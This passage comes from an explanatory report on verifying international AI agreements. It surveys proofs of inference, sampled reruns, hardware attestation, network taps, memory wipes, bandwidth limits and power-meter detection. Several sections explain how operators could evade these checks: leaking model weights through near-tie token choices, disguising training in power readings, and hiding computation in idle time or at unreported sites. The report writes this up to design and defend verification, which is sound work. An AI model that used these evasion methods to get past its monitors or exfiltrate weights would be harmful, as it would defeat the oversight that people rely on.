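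Mixed hardware weakens the check. When the honest baseline for the largest model included two types of chip, the standard score could no longer detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Matching the hardware or giving more weight to rare large gaps fixed this. One common software package differed from the reference about as much as a deliberate quantization of the model's working memory did. The parties to an agreement would have to decide beforehand which set-ups count as honest, and each one they add widens the tolerance. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, so the parties would also need tests of that.

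Under an agreement on training, the most important deviation to detect is a change to the weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* tests this directly on two small models. A single training step on one example moved the models' output scores by a total of at least 471, while rounding moved them by at most 10.9. A verifier who can see the complete scores should therefore notice even a tiny update. A verifier who sees only tokens would need many more tokens, because such a small update changes few of the model's choices.

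### What could hide in the tolerance

A covert channel is a way to pass information through traffic that appears to comply. A dishonest server can send either of two tokens at each near-tie without arousing suspicion, so each choice can carry one bit. Rinberg and colleagues studied how an intruder who controls an inference server could steal the weights this way, by disguising them as ordinary replies. A state could use the same method to get data out of its own monitored data centre.

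Their detector estimates how likely rounding differences alone are to produce each token under the known seed. Tokens that are likely enough count as safe. An unlikely token counts as suspicious if it is among the model's eight highest-scoring choices and as dangerous otherwise. A suspicious token can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whereas a free choice from a vocabulary of 130,000 can carry about 17. For a model with 30 billion weights, the team calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity. With a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would then take more than 200 days instead of one.

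The paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If these are rates per token and the errors are independent, the detector would flag about 87% of honest 200-token replies at 1%, and about 2% at 0.01%. The paper doesn't specify when a flag should trigger an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an alarm that triggers at the first dangerous token, and it went off in at least 98% of honest runs of 250 replies.

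They therefore propose a monitor that accumulates evidence. It starts with a score of 1 and looks in each reply for a mismatch that is hard to explain by rounding. It then multiplies the score by

1 + λ(A − b)

where A is 1 if the reply has such a mismatch and 0 if not, b is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies have one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. With b = 10% and λ = 5, a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5 and a clean reply halves it. For honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that such a score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing as much again for a bad estimate of b, the designers put the total risk of a false alarm at 1%. An agreement might run for decades, so a limit that doesn't grow with time is valuable. It holds only while the prompts,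 model and software stay like those used to estimate b.

The monitor caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 replies. But a prover would know the seed and could restrict itself to near-ties. The monitor caught such an attacker every time on one model, at 0.026 bits per token, but never within 250 replies on another, even at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, a service that writes 100 billion tokens a day could leak about 375 megabytes daily. Leaking a terabyte of weights would take about seven years, but a 10-kilobyte file of code would take a few seconds. A tolerant check can therefore stop bulk theft of weights but not the leak of a small secret.

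### Making the rerun exact

If the service always gave exactly the same result for the same input, the verifier could reject any mismatch and the near-tie channel would disappear. One way to do this is to fix the order of the arithmetic regardless of load. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, repeated runs of a prompt gave one distinct reply instead of 80, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a case where one request for a deterministic answer cut the speed of the whole batch of 11 by 56%.

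Newer systems do better, although their figures come from different models and hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay on H100-generation chips. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each batch so that the fast standard code always adds numbers in the same order. It handled 15% to 324% more work than systems that make every operation independent of the batch.

A setting labelled "deterministic" may not make scores match, though. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) tested the deterministic modes of two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang. With a small Gemma model, all four configurations gave different scores in every kind of test. In one configuration, scores from producing tokens one by one matched scores from reading them together in only 5 of 384 comparisons, and a fast rerun depends on that match. The paper's own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across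 seven models and has a machine-checked proof, but it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes.

Cankaya argues that providers needn't slow down. On Nvidia chips, the same operations in the same order gave identical results every time, except in a few routines where parallel additions can happen in a varying order. The prover only has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it split the model, the software versions and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. In a test on part of a model with 4 billion weights, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. A verifier could therefore check results without owning the same type of chip as the prover. The program doesn't yet handle chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier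 models.

Checking the exact rounding can also reveal undeclared work that a tolerant check would miss. If a prover reported a batch of four requests but added an undeclared fifth, the rounding of the four declared replies might change. This check would not work with code that gives the same result for every batch size. It does not always work with ordinary code either, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, as did all batch sizes when the model read prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

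### Trusting the chip

In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement of what it is running. At the factory, the maker puts a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash, so the prover can't replay an old statement. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate and the hash against a list of approved software. To cover the model as well, the approved software has to hash the weights and run only those on the approved-model register.

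Having the chip sign statements about what it is running takes almost no computation, keeps the weights in protected memory, and uses technology already on sale. It works well for a customer who trusts the chip's maker more than the cloud company, but rival states would find it harder to rely on. If China wanted to check American data centres that use Nvidia chips, it would have to believe that neither Nvidia nor the US government had kept copies of the signing keys, because anyone with a key could sign false statements on any computer. If the United States wanted to check Nvidia chips in China, it might trust the designer, but the Chinese government could take the chips to a laboratory and try to extract the keys. Researchers have repeatedly extracted keys from commercial chips in their possession. For Chinese chips in China, the United States would have neither a designer it trusted nor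 a way to keep the chips out of the Chinese government's hands.

Inspecting the chips would not settle whether they can be trusted. Cankaya's system overview cites researchers who sabotaged a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The change left the layout intact and was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The overview also reports that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya therefore advises against looking for a chip that both rivals trust. In the sealed room, each side needs to trust only its own machine, and the shared parts are simple optical components that both can examine. Attestation could still be an extra layer, since a cheat would have to defeat it as well as the other safeguards.

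| | Zero-knowledge proof | Sampled recomputation | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier must trust | The cryptography and its own checking software | The random draw and the machine that does the rerun | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and the security of the chip in its owner's hands |
| Cost | About 72 times ordinary inference for each reply proved | About one ordinary run or less for each reply checked; exact matching may also slow the service | Almost no computation, but chips need physical protection |
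| Secrecy of weights | Hidden from the verifier | Secret weights need a sealed room | Hidden while the chip's protection holds |
| Readiness | Prototype for up to 1,024 tokens | Usable now for public weights; the sealed room is only a design | On sale, but unsuitable on its own between rivals |

Sampled recomputation is the obvious choice for models with public weights. For models with secret weights, the parties must either pay for proofs or build a room that both sides accept. A proof might not settle a dispute over a rerun, because FlashProve proves what the whole-number version of a model does, while the dispute would concern the floating-point version. Reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a zero-knowledge proof remains an open problem. A mismatch could result from cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, so a state caught cheating could blame a malfunction.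 Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice.

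## What does a valid proof of inference leave unproved?

A valid proof of inference establishes at most that the prover knows weights w that fit the commitment c, and that running the model with those weights on input x gives output y. This would remain true even if engineers removed every limit of today's proof systems, so that proofs required no extra computation, covered conversations of any length, matched the service's arithmetic exactly and could not be forged.

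A valid proof of inference does not show how the prover obtained the weights, what other outputs it produced, what else its chips did that day, or what other chips it has. A party that wants to train a forbidden model can exploit any of these gaps without submitting a false proof.

### How the weights were made

A model commitment depends only on the finished weights, so it would be just as valid if the developer had trained them with ten times the permitted computation.

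Under an agreement that allows models trained with up to 10²⁵ FLOP, a state could secretly train one with 10²⁶ and submit it to the approved-model register with a false history that puts the total at 8 × 10²⁴. If the registrar believed the history, every reply from the model would carry a valid proof that it came from an approved model, but "approved" would mean only that the model's commitment is on the register.

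The registrar could test the model first, and might become suspicious if it performed much better than its declared computation would suggest. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that algorithmic progress keeps making models trained with small amounts of computation more capable, so the state could attribute the performance to a new method. The problem returns with every update, because a changed model needs a new commitment and a new history. Confirming a history requires evidence about the training run itself.

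Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, makes a model's origins even harder to control. Suppose a company buys 10 million replies of 1,000 tokens each, all with valid proofs, from an approved model with 100 billion active weights. The company then trains a freely available model with 10 billion weights on those replies in an unmonitored building. By the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per weight per token, this takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 17 days.

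Writing the replies took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than three times as much as the training. So most of the computation for the distillation was permitted inference, with a proof for every reply. This ratio depends on the size of the new model. If it were as large as the approved one, training it would take three times as much computation as writing the replies.

The proofs could even help the company by assuring it that the replies came from the expensive model. Constantin notes that AI labs have accused rivals of distillation campaigns this year, and that customers of routing services could use FlashProve to check that they hadn't received a distilled model. A distilled model has different weights, so it can't match the original's commitment. The check detects someone passing off a distilled model as the original, but not someone who makes one and uses it privately.

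In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, partly because the Chinese companies would have to distil from weaker models. If so, keeping very capable models off the register would also hold back unapproved models somewhat, though it would not stop anyone from distilling the models already on it.

### Outputs without a proof

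A company could answer nine million customer requests a day with an approved model, M, and prove every answer, while its researchers send another million requests a day to an unregistered model, N, without proving those answers. All nine million proofs would be valid, even though a tenth of the company's replies came from N.

Sampling would not reveal this even if the verifier checked all nine million recorded replies, because it can draw only from those replies, and all of them are genuine.

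A customer who has paid for M will complain if a proof is missing, but the company's researchers know that they are using N and have no reason to. Proofs therefore protect customers better than they protect the other parties to an agreement, who may worry most about what a company does with its best models internally.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers a rule that would make companies wait before using new models internally. To enforce it, auditors would have to check that the company used no restricted model internally, and that models serving outside customers weren't doing AI research that someone then secretly passed back to the company. A proof of inference would not help with the second check, because it doesn't show who read a reply or what they used it for.

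Better cryptography can't make a party submit an output it has decided to leave out. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use. Commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them, but none was rated adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. The ratings cover today's mechanisms, not a flawless proof system. However, the mechanisms' readiness depended on the cooperation of whoever ran the models, and a perfect proof would also depend on that cooperation.

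### What else the machine did

A data centre with 10,000 H100s that customers keep busy 60% of the time has idle time equal to 4,000 full-time chips. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 475 H100-years, so the operator could finish the run in about 43 days by using all the idle time. Switching between inference and training would use up some of that time, and the operator would need memory for both. But customers would get the same replies, and every proof of inference would still pass.

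Cankaya uses a term from cryptography, the covert adversary, for a party that exploits any gap in the checks but complies wherever it would probably be caught. In a data centre where every reply needs a proof, such a party would answer customers honestly and cheat between requests. Cankaya also warns that rounding errors nobody can verify may let it alter the inference software and hide extra computation. Exact proofs would prevent this, but the party could still cheat while the hardware is idle between requests.

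The proof does not show which machine did the work. Because FlashProve works from stored records, an operator could serve customers from one data centre and claim that the proofs describe work done in another. To tie the proofs to a building and rule out other work there, a verifier needs physical evidence, such as the power-meter readings that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) used to detect training hidden in a declared inference workload.

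### Other machines

Even perfect monitoring of the reported sites would not detect training at an unreported one, like the tenth data centre in the earlier example. With 10,000 H100s, the hidden site could finish the same training run in about 17 days without changing what the monitored chips do.

The hidden chips don't all have to be in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a state could split a large training run among several small data centres that look harmless. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise warns that training spread over many smaller clusters is increasingly successful.

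The number of chips needed to break a rule depends on the rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study a proposed type of AI chip with a built-in processor that could make verifiable claims about the chip's work. They estimate that a cheat would need to tamper with a large number of these chips to get around rules on developing models, but only a few to get around rules on fine-tuning. The same is presumably true of unreported chips. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, so a state with an approved model's weights could make an unrestricted version on a small hidden cluster and use it there.

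Aarne and Petrie point out that chips outside the system don't matter if an agreement covers only what particular parties do with particular computers. But they expect most real policy goals to require some assurance about every relevant party, and a ban on unapproved training does require it.

Lifland says auditors must verify both that the computing they can see follows the declared allocation and that no computing is happening outside what they can see. Proofs of inference help only with the first task.

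### What to conclude when every check passes

A government that has watched a rival pass a million checks may feel that it has less to worry about. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which its suspicion ought to change. Let T mean that the rival is secretly training at an unreported site, and E that every check at the monitored sites passes:

P(T | E) / P(not T | E) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | not T)]

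The left side is the odds of secret training after the checks, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before them. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how often the checks would pass if the rival were cheating, divided by how often they would pass if it were not.

Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the state is cheating, which is odds of 1 to 4. Equipment sometimes fails, so even an honest state passes every check in only 99% of months. If the hidden site has no effect on the monitored ones, a cheating state also passes in 99% of months. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.99 = 1, so a month of passed checks leaves the odds at 1 to 4 and the suspicion at 20%. More checks of the same kind don't help, because each multiplies the odds by 1.

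These checks would not deter the rival from training elsewhere either. If the proofs are the only means of detection, the chance of discovery in the earlier deterrence calculation is zero for an unreported site, so any gain to the state would make cheating worthwhile.

The result assumes that secret training elsewhere does not change the chance that the monitored sites pass. That would be false if the state had to take chips from the monitored sites to equip its hidden one. Suppose it has 100,000 monitored chips and a declared workload that needs 80,000 of them. It could remove 10,000 and still serve every customer, but if it removed 30,000, it would have to turn some away. The proofs for the replies it did send would still be valid, so the verifier would have to count replies or chips to notice the shortfall.

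How much a clean record should lower the government's suspicion depends on how likely it thinks a cheat would be to use monitored chips. The figures below assume that the checks would expose nine in ten cases of unapproved training on monitored chips, and none on chips the state never declared.

| If the rival cheated, it would use | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
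| Only undeclared chips | 1 | 20% |
| Either kind, with equal probability | 0.55 | 12% |
| Only diverted monitored chips | 0.1 | 2.4% |

In the middle case, even checks that exposed every diversion would lower the suspicion only to 11%. To lower it further, the government needs evidence about undeclared chips, which has to come from outside the monitored data centres.

The assumption also fails if the state wants to run its new model on monitored hardware. Flawless proofs would stop it from passing off the model's replies as an approved model's. It would have to register the model under a false history or send replies without proofs, and either might reveal the unapproved training. A state that meant to sell the model to the public would therefore risk being caught.

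A state that wanted the model for weapons design or AI research could keep it at the hidden site, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. At the rate assumed for the training run, 100 H100s could process about 17 billion tokens a day with the 100-billion-weight model. They would process fewer when writing long replies, but still enough for a large research programme. The likelihood ratio therefore stays very close to 1 for a state with undeclared chips and a private use for the model, which is the kind of state that parties to an agreement have most reason to worry about.

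### What the proofs do establish

A valid proof does let outside testers tie their results to the model in service, which Pogorelec notes they can't do now. A company could give the testers a cautious model and its customers a different one, or fine-tune the model after the tests. If the testers publish the commitment to the weights of the model they tested, anyone who receives a reply with a valid proof can check that those weights produced it.

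The provider also can't add instructions to the prompt without the customer being able to detect it. The input x is part of the statement being proved, so a proof for a prompt with added instructions would not verify against the prompt the customer sent.

The safety tests may still not apply to the way people use the model. Ansari observes that models increasingly gain abilities after training, for example when they spend more computation on a problem or work inside software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. A model that was harmless as a chatbot might be dangerous in such a system, even though its weights and commitment are unchanged. The proof would confirm that the testers had examined this model, but not that they had done so under these conditions.

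Proofs also prevent anyone from swapping or altering a model's reply undetected. Anthropic gives the examples of a routing service that swaps models and an attacker who tampers with the stream of tokens. Neither could produce a valid proof for the altered reply. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that developers have their own reason to want this protection, because it guards deployed models against insiders. Companies might therefore build much of the technology before any treaty required it.

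A proof of inference can also show that a model tried something and failed. 智东西 relays an example from Anthropic's announcement in which a provider proves that a given model spent at least a million tokens examining a software patch and found no vulnerability. This proves that the search took place, but the patch may still be unsafe because the model may have missed something. Parties to an agreement could use the same method to check that a developer ran a promised safety test on a registered model.

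Anthropic claims only that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". 智东西 explains that some policy proposals would require companies to use their hardware for inference instead of training stronger models, and that a regulator could ask for proofs of the inference done over a certain period. According to the article, the proofs show that this inference took place but can't rule out that the company was training other models at the same time. Razzaq omits that limit when listing the uses and writes that regulators could confirm that hardware serves inference, but with proofs alone they could confirm only that some hardware had served some inference.

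Valid proofs of inference establish a minimum amount of declared work. If a company proves 10 trillion tokens of inference by a model with 100 billion active weights, then by the rule of thumb of 2 FLOP per active weight per token, its chips did at least 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of declared work. A regulator could subtract this from the amount the chips could have done in that time to find how much remains unexplained, but it would have to get the chips' capacity from a source other than the proofs.

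Proposals for an inference-only regime usually include this second step. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines the approach as establishing that monitored computers run only inference with permitted models. Lui lists sampled recomputation or zero-knowledge proofs as methods, together with measures to account for undeclared computation. Lui thinks the approach is worth developing but warns against devoting most technical and political effort to it.

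The near-term alternative may be cruder. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a blogger who signs as David (in Somerville) and says he is no expert argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed shut. On this view, verification tools would let the data centres reopen.

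## Can a monitored data centre be shown to run only declared inference?

Proofs and reruns test correctness, meaning that what the prover declared is true. To show that a site ran only approved models, the verifier must also establish completeness, meaning that the prover declared everything it should have. Checks on individual outputs can't establish this. The verifier needs equipment in the building to record everything the computers send out, and then to find out whether the declared work accounts for nearly everything they could have done.

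Cankaya's draft system overview, which proposed the sealed room described earlier, covers such equipment from the cables to the verdict. The design keeps the existing AI chips and adds mostly off-the-shelf parts. These should cost less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1%, because Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on the price.

### From the cable to the verdict

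The design groups the AI chips into pods of perhaps a few hundred. Inside a pod, the chips exchange enormous amounts of intermediate results over their own fast network, which nobody records. Prompts, replies and files enter and leave over a slower fibre link, and the monitoring happens there:

1. A network tap, a device that reads the data passing through a cable, fingerprints everything on the link. It hashes the traffic in groups of packets, without working out whether they belong to a prompt, a reply or an engineer's login session.
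2. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier. The prover receives an identical copy and computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic, which shows that the tap sent nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the traffic and writes a manifest that says what each stretch of hashes contains, such as the reply to a particular request.
4. At any later time, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends the list into the sealed room over a one-way link.
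5. The prover supplies the traffic behind those hashes, along with the details needed to rerun the work exactly.
6. In the room, the computers of both sides and the third party check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the declared model. They also check whether the work was inference or training, whether the model is on the register, and whether anyone used it for a forbidden purpose.
7. A verdict leaves the room only if all the computers agree. If they found nothing wrong, it need contain only the hashes they checked.

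A prover who can't produce the traffic, or produces traffic that doesn't match the hash, fails outright. If a rerun gives a different output, or the computers in the room produce conflicting results, an investigation follows.

The taps also cover replies that a company leaves out of its proofs. The company in the earlier example proved nine-tenths of its replies and left out those from an unregistered model, N. A tap would hash every reply, including N's, and the company could not later produce traffic from the approved model that matched the hashes of N's replies. The chance that a random sample of 100 replies would include none of N's is about 1 in 38,000.

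The hashes also let the verifier recheck old traffic with better software. A prover who hides something today therefore has to evade detection by both current software and any software developed while the records still exist.

This works only if the declared activity accounts for practically every byte that leaves a pod. Real links also carry software updates, logins and system messages, and Cankaya asks engineers how much of that traffic a prover could reproduce. Ordinary network software splits the same data into packets differently each time, but according to Cankaya, unpublished work has shown that custom software can make the packets identical on every run.

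A prover could also hide data in packet headers or packet timing. A device called an active warden removes such signals by rewriting headers and evening out the timing. Researchers at Rice University built one from a programmable network switch. An agreement would probably need a version with its logic fixed in hardware, so that nobody could reprogram it, but no one has built one yet.

### What each side has to trust

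The prover has to let a rival's equipment read its most confidential traffic, while the verifier has to rely on equipment in a building the prover owns. Attempts to build complex electronics that rivals both trust have failed, so the design lets each side check the other's devices from outside.

A tap could send the correct hashes but hide extra information in the brightness or timing of its light signal. The prover therefore passes the signal through its own gateway, which removes anything hidden in the light by converting it to electricity and back. The verifier can't trust that gateway, so a glass splitter returns a copy of the gateway's output to the verifier's device, which checks that the hashes are unchanged.

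| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side protects itself |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Verifier | The prover recomputes every hash |
| Gateway that cleans the tap's signal | Prover | The verifier compares the signal before and after |
| Computers in the sealed room | Each side relies only on its own | Nothing leaves unless all the answers match |
| Glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Both | Either side can take them apart, since they contain no computing parts |
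| Guards, cameras and sensors | Both | Mixed teams watch the site and each other |

Rerunning a large model takes fast chips, which are too complex to trust fully even if they come from a friendly supplier. Each side therefore puts a very simple computer in charge of a fast one. The simple computer gives the fast one the inputs but withholds the output that the prover claimed, so that a sabotaged chip can't fake a match. The simple computer then compares the two outputs itself.

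*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a similar idea to the tap by having processors from rival parties check one another's hashes. The paper excludes undeclared computers from its scope.

The design also requires the verifier to know who enters the building and what they touch, and to suppress radio, sound and power-line signals that could carry data past the tap. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. One kilobit per second is about 11 megabytes a day. At that rate, copying out a 10-gigabyte model would take about two and a half years, but a hidden model could still send out more than two million tokens of text a day.

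### Does the declared work fill the machine?

A tap can't see work whose results stay inside the pod. Capacity accounting tries to limit such work by checking that the declared work explains nearly all the computation or memory the machines could have supplied. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a simple formula for audits of cloud customers:

computation = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

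Most of the difficulty comes from utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. A pod of 250 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could in theory perform 2.2 × 10²² FLOP in a day. If its operator declares 20 billion tokens for that day from a model with 100 billion active weights, they account for 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 19% of the maximum. But no real workload keeps a chip at its peak. At the sustained speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second used earlier, the same tokens would account for 46%. The unexplained 54% would still be almost eight times the compute that the company in the earlier distillation example needed to train its 10-billion-weight copy.

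*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on measures that governments could install at short notice, describes a better method. The verifier reruns a sample of the declared requests, measures the chip-hours and memory they need, scales these figures up to the full workload, and compares them with what the pod has. If the declared requests need 230 of every 250 chip-hours, 8% remains for anything else, plus any error in the estimate.

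A prover could inflate the total by claiming to serve its customers with wasteful software. Exact reruns would help, and Cankaya suggests using the rounding they reproduce to check how busy the chips were. Idle time is harder to account for because customers don't send requests at a steady rate, and a pod that sits idle for a third of the night leaves as much capacity unexplained as one that spends that time training. The parties would have to switch idle chips off or occupy them with something the verifier can check.

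### Challenging and wiping memory

A training run must store its weights, so a verifier can also look for the storage they take up. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen addresses and times the answers. According to Cankaya, a server's own working memory responds in about 0.1 microseconds and a very fast disk in 3 to 6 microseconds, while fetching data from another server adds 1 to 2 microseconds. A late answer therefore suggests that the data was stored outside the server's working memory.

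To use this to wipe the machine's memory, the verifier has the machine fill all of it with random data before the challenge. The data must be impossible to compress and slow to generate, or the machine could store a short program and compute each answer on request. If every answer is correct and prompt, the memory has no room left for a half-trained model. The prover then reloads the approved weights through a channel that checks them against the register.

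The sampling is easy. A rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19,200 gigabytes of memory, so a hidden one-gigabyte model would fill about 0.005% of it. Reading about 58,000 random addresses would give a 95% chance of hitting that gigabyte, and at 10 microseconds a read this takes less than a second. It is much harder to be sure how much memory the rack has. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* mentions memory that only a chip's built-in software can reach, and Cankaya worries about spare storage cells that a wipe can't erase.

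Wipes also take time. Cankaya estimates tens of minutes to fill a pod's working memory and hours to fill its disks. A 20-minute wipe would take up 1.4% of the pod's time if done daily and a third if done hourly. The distillation run from the earlier example would take 250 H100s only about 100 minutes, so a daily wipe could easily come too late to interrupt it. The wipe would still destroy the finished model unless the prover had already copied it out of the pod.

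Researchers have used related tests on phones and single GPUs, usually with the timer next to the memory. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timer on a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Amodo has begun what Cankaya describes as early-stage experiments on wiping memory for AI verification.

### Limiting the flow of data

When many chips train a model together, they must exchange gradients, the lists of adjustments to the weights, after each step or every few steps. Inference on text needs far less communication between racks. A limit on bandwidth between racks can therefore hinder training while allowing inference, and the verifier only has to measure how much data passes, not interpret it.

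*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes two ways to limit bandwidth between racks. Inspectors could unplug the fast cables, which carry around 400 gigabytes a second, and leave connections of about 100 megabytes a second. A stricter limit would use simple devices on the cables to hold traffic to 100 kilobytes a second. The essay bases that figure on Google, which had computing capacity equal to about 3 million H100 chips in late 2025 and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. For a rack with the capacity of 100 H100s, that is roughly 6,000 tokens a second, or a little over 20 kilobytes of text. The essay's author thinks both limits could be in place securely with a year of preparation.

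A 10-gigabyte gradient takes 0.025 seconds to cross the fast cable, 100 seconds under the first limit and about 28 hours under the second. The second limit would therefore prevent ordinary training across racks, but it would also rule out services that produce video.

But a bandwidth limit between racks does not slow training that fits within one rack, and in Cankaya's design a whole pod keeps its fast internal network. The distilled model in the example could train inside a single pod at full speed. Sending out its weights, about 10 gigabytes at one byte each, would then take 28 hours at 100 kilobytes a second if nobody checked the traffic's content. If reruns left only 1% of the traffic free to carry hidden data, the same transfer would take almost four months.

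### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power cable might reveal undeclared work without touching the operator's chips or software. To find out how much hidden work such a meter would miss, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple model:

P = r · F + P₀

The metered power is P = P₀ + rF, where P₀ is the power the machine draws regardless of how many operations it runs, F is the number of operations per second, and r is the energy per operation. The verifier sees only P and can't work out F from it alone, because the operator can change r, which depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage.

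On an A100, an older Nvidia chip, 16-bit operations took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and the cheapest hidden operation took 0.51. The chip's idle power varied over a range of 41 watts. An operator whose declared work runs cheaply can spend the difference between its real energy use and the most an honest run might have used. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, the energy available for hiding work is enough for

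h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 = 2.14h + 0.26

of that capacity, where the 0.26 comes from the uncertain idle power. The hidden work must also fit into the remaining time. An A100 handles 8-bit whole numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so that time has room for up to 2(1 − h). The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, then, the meter can't exclude hidden work greater than everything the chip could have done in its declared format.

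That is an upper limit, since a real run may not achieve every saving at once. When the team tried it on a chip, they hid work equal to 41% of its capacity while using no more energy than an honest run. More information narrows the limit:

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter can't exclude, as a multiple of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
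| Also the energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs as much energy as the language-model layers tested | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip's memory stayed loaded throughout | 0.059 |

Lowering the limit to 0.34 requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, and there is no deployable way to read that without trusting the operator. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock. The last two rows rest on assumptions about what a cheat would run, and all the figures come from one chip model. If 0.059 held for a whole site, an operator with 100,000 chips there could still hide the work of 5,900.

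The pattern of a site's power use over time is a better guide to the kind of work it is doing than its total energy use. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power falls and rises about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by the same three researchers, uses a method borrowed from sonar to track this rhythm as it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of the periods without a large training run. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

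An operator can disguise training by making its rhythm irregular. The best such disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still detected 87% of the disguised runs. In a small test, disguised training also needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

All the power readings in that study came from a simulation. The training part follows published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with a real site. Other work with a regular cycle, such as large batches of automated tests, could also set off an alarm.

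### Watching one GPU for 23 hours

In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported measurements from a real chip. A coil clamped around a power cable recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours while the chip ran a language model with 168 million weights.

Earlier detectors had learned from labelled examples of training and inference. Two of them reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but one detected only 43% of training when the disguise was not among its examples. Kimpson instead gave the detector recordings of declared work only, which consisted of reading prompts, writing replies and sitting idle. The detector flags anything that differs from those recordings, so it needs no examples of cheating.

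The detector divides the recording into five-second windows, describes the shape of the current in each with 25 numbers, and scores how unusual those numbers are. The threshold is the score that 5% of windows exceed in a separate recording of declared work. To avoid reacting to a single odd window, the monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows are over the threshold.

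The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. On the test day, the chip switched repeatedly between declared inference and episodes of training lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that counted. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the rest was 3.0 seconds.

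The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The alarm came during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. The monitor observed less than half an hour of declared inference on the test day, all of it writing replies. It raised no alarms during that inference, but a test this short is still compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour.

An alarm means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor's alarm was on almost constantly during ordinary computing unrelated to AI. The monitor also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so produced no new model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not by itself show a violation.

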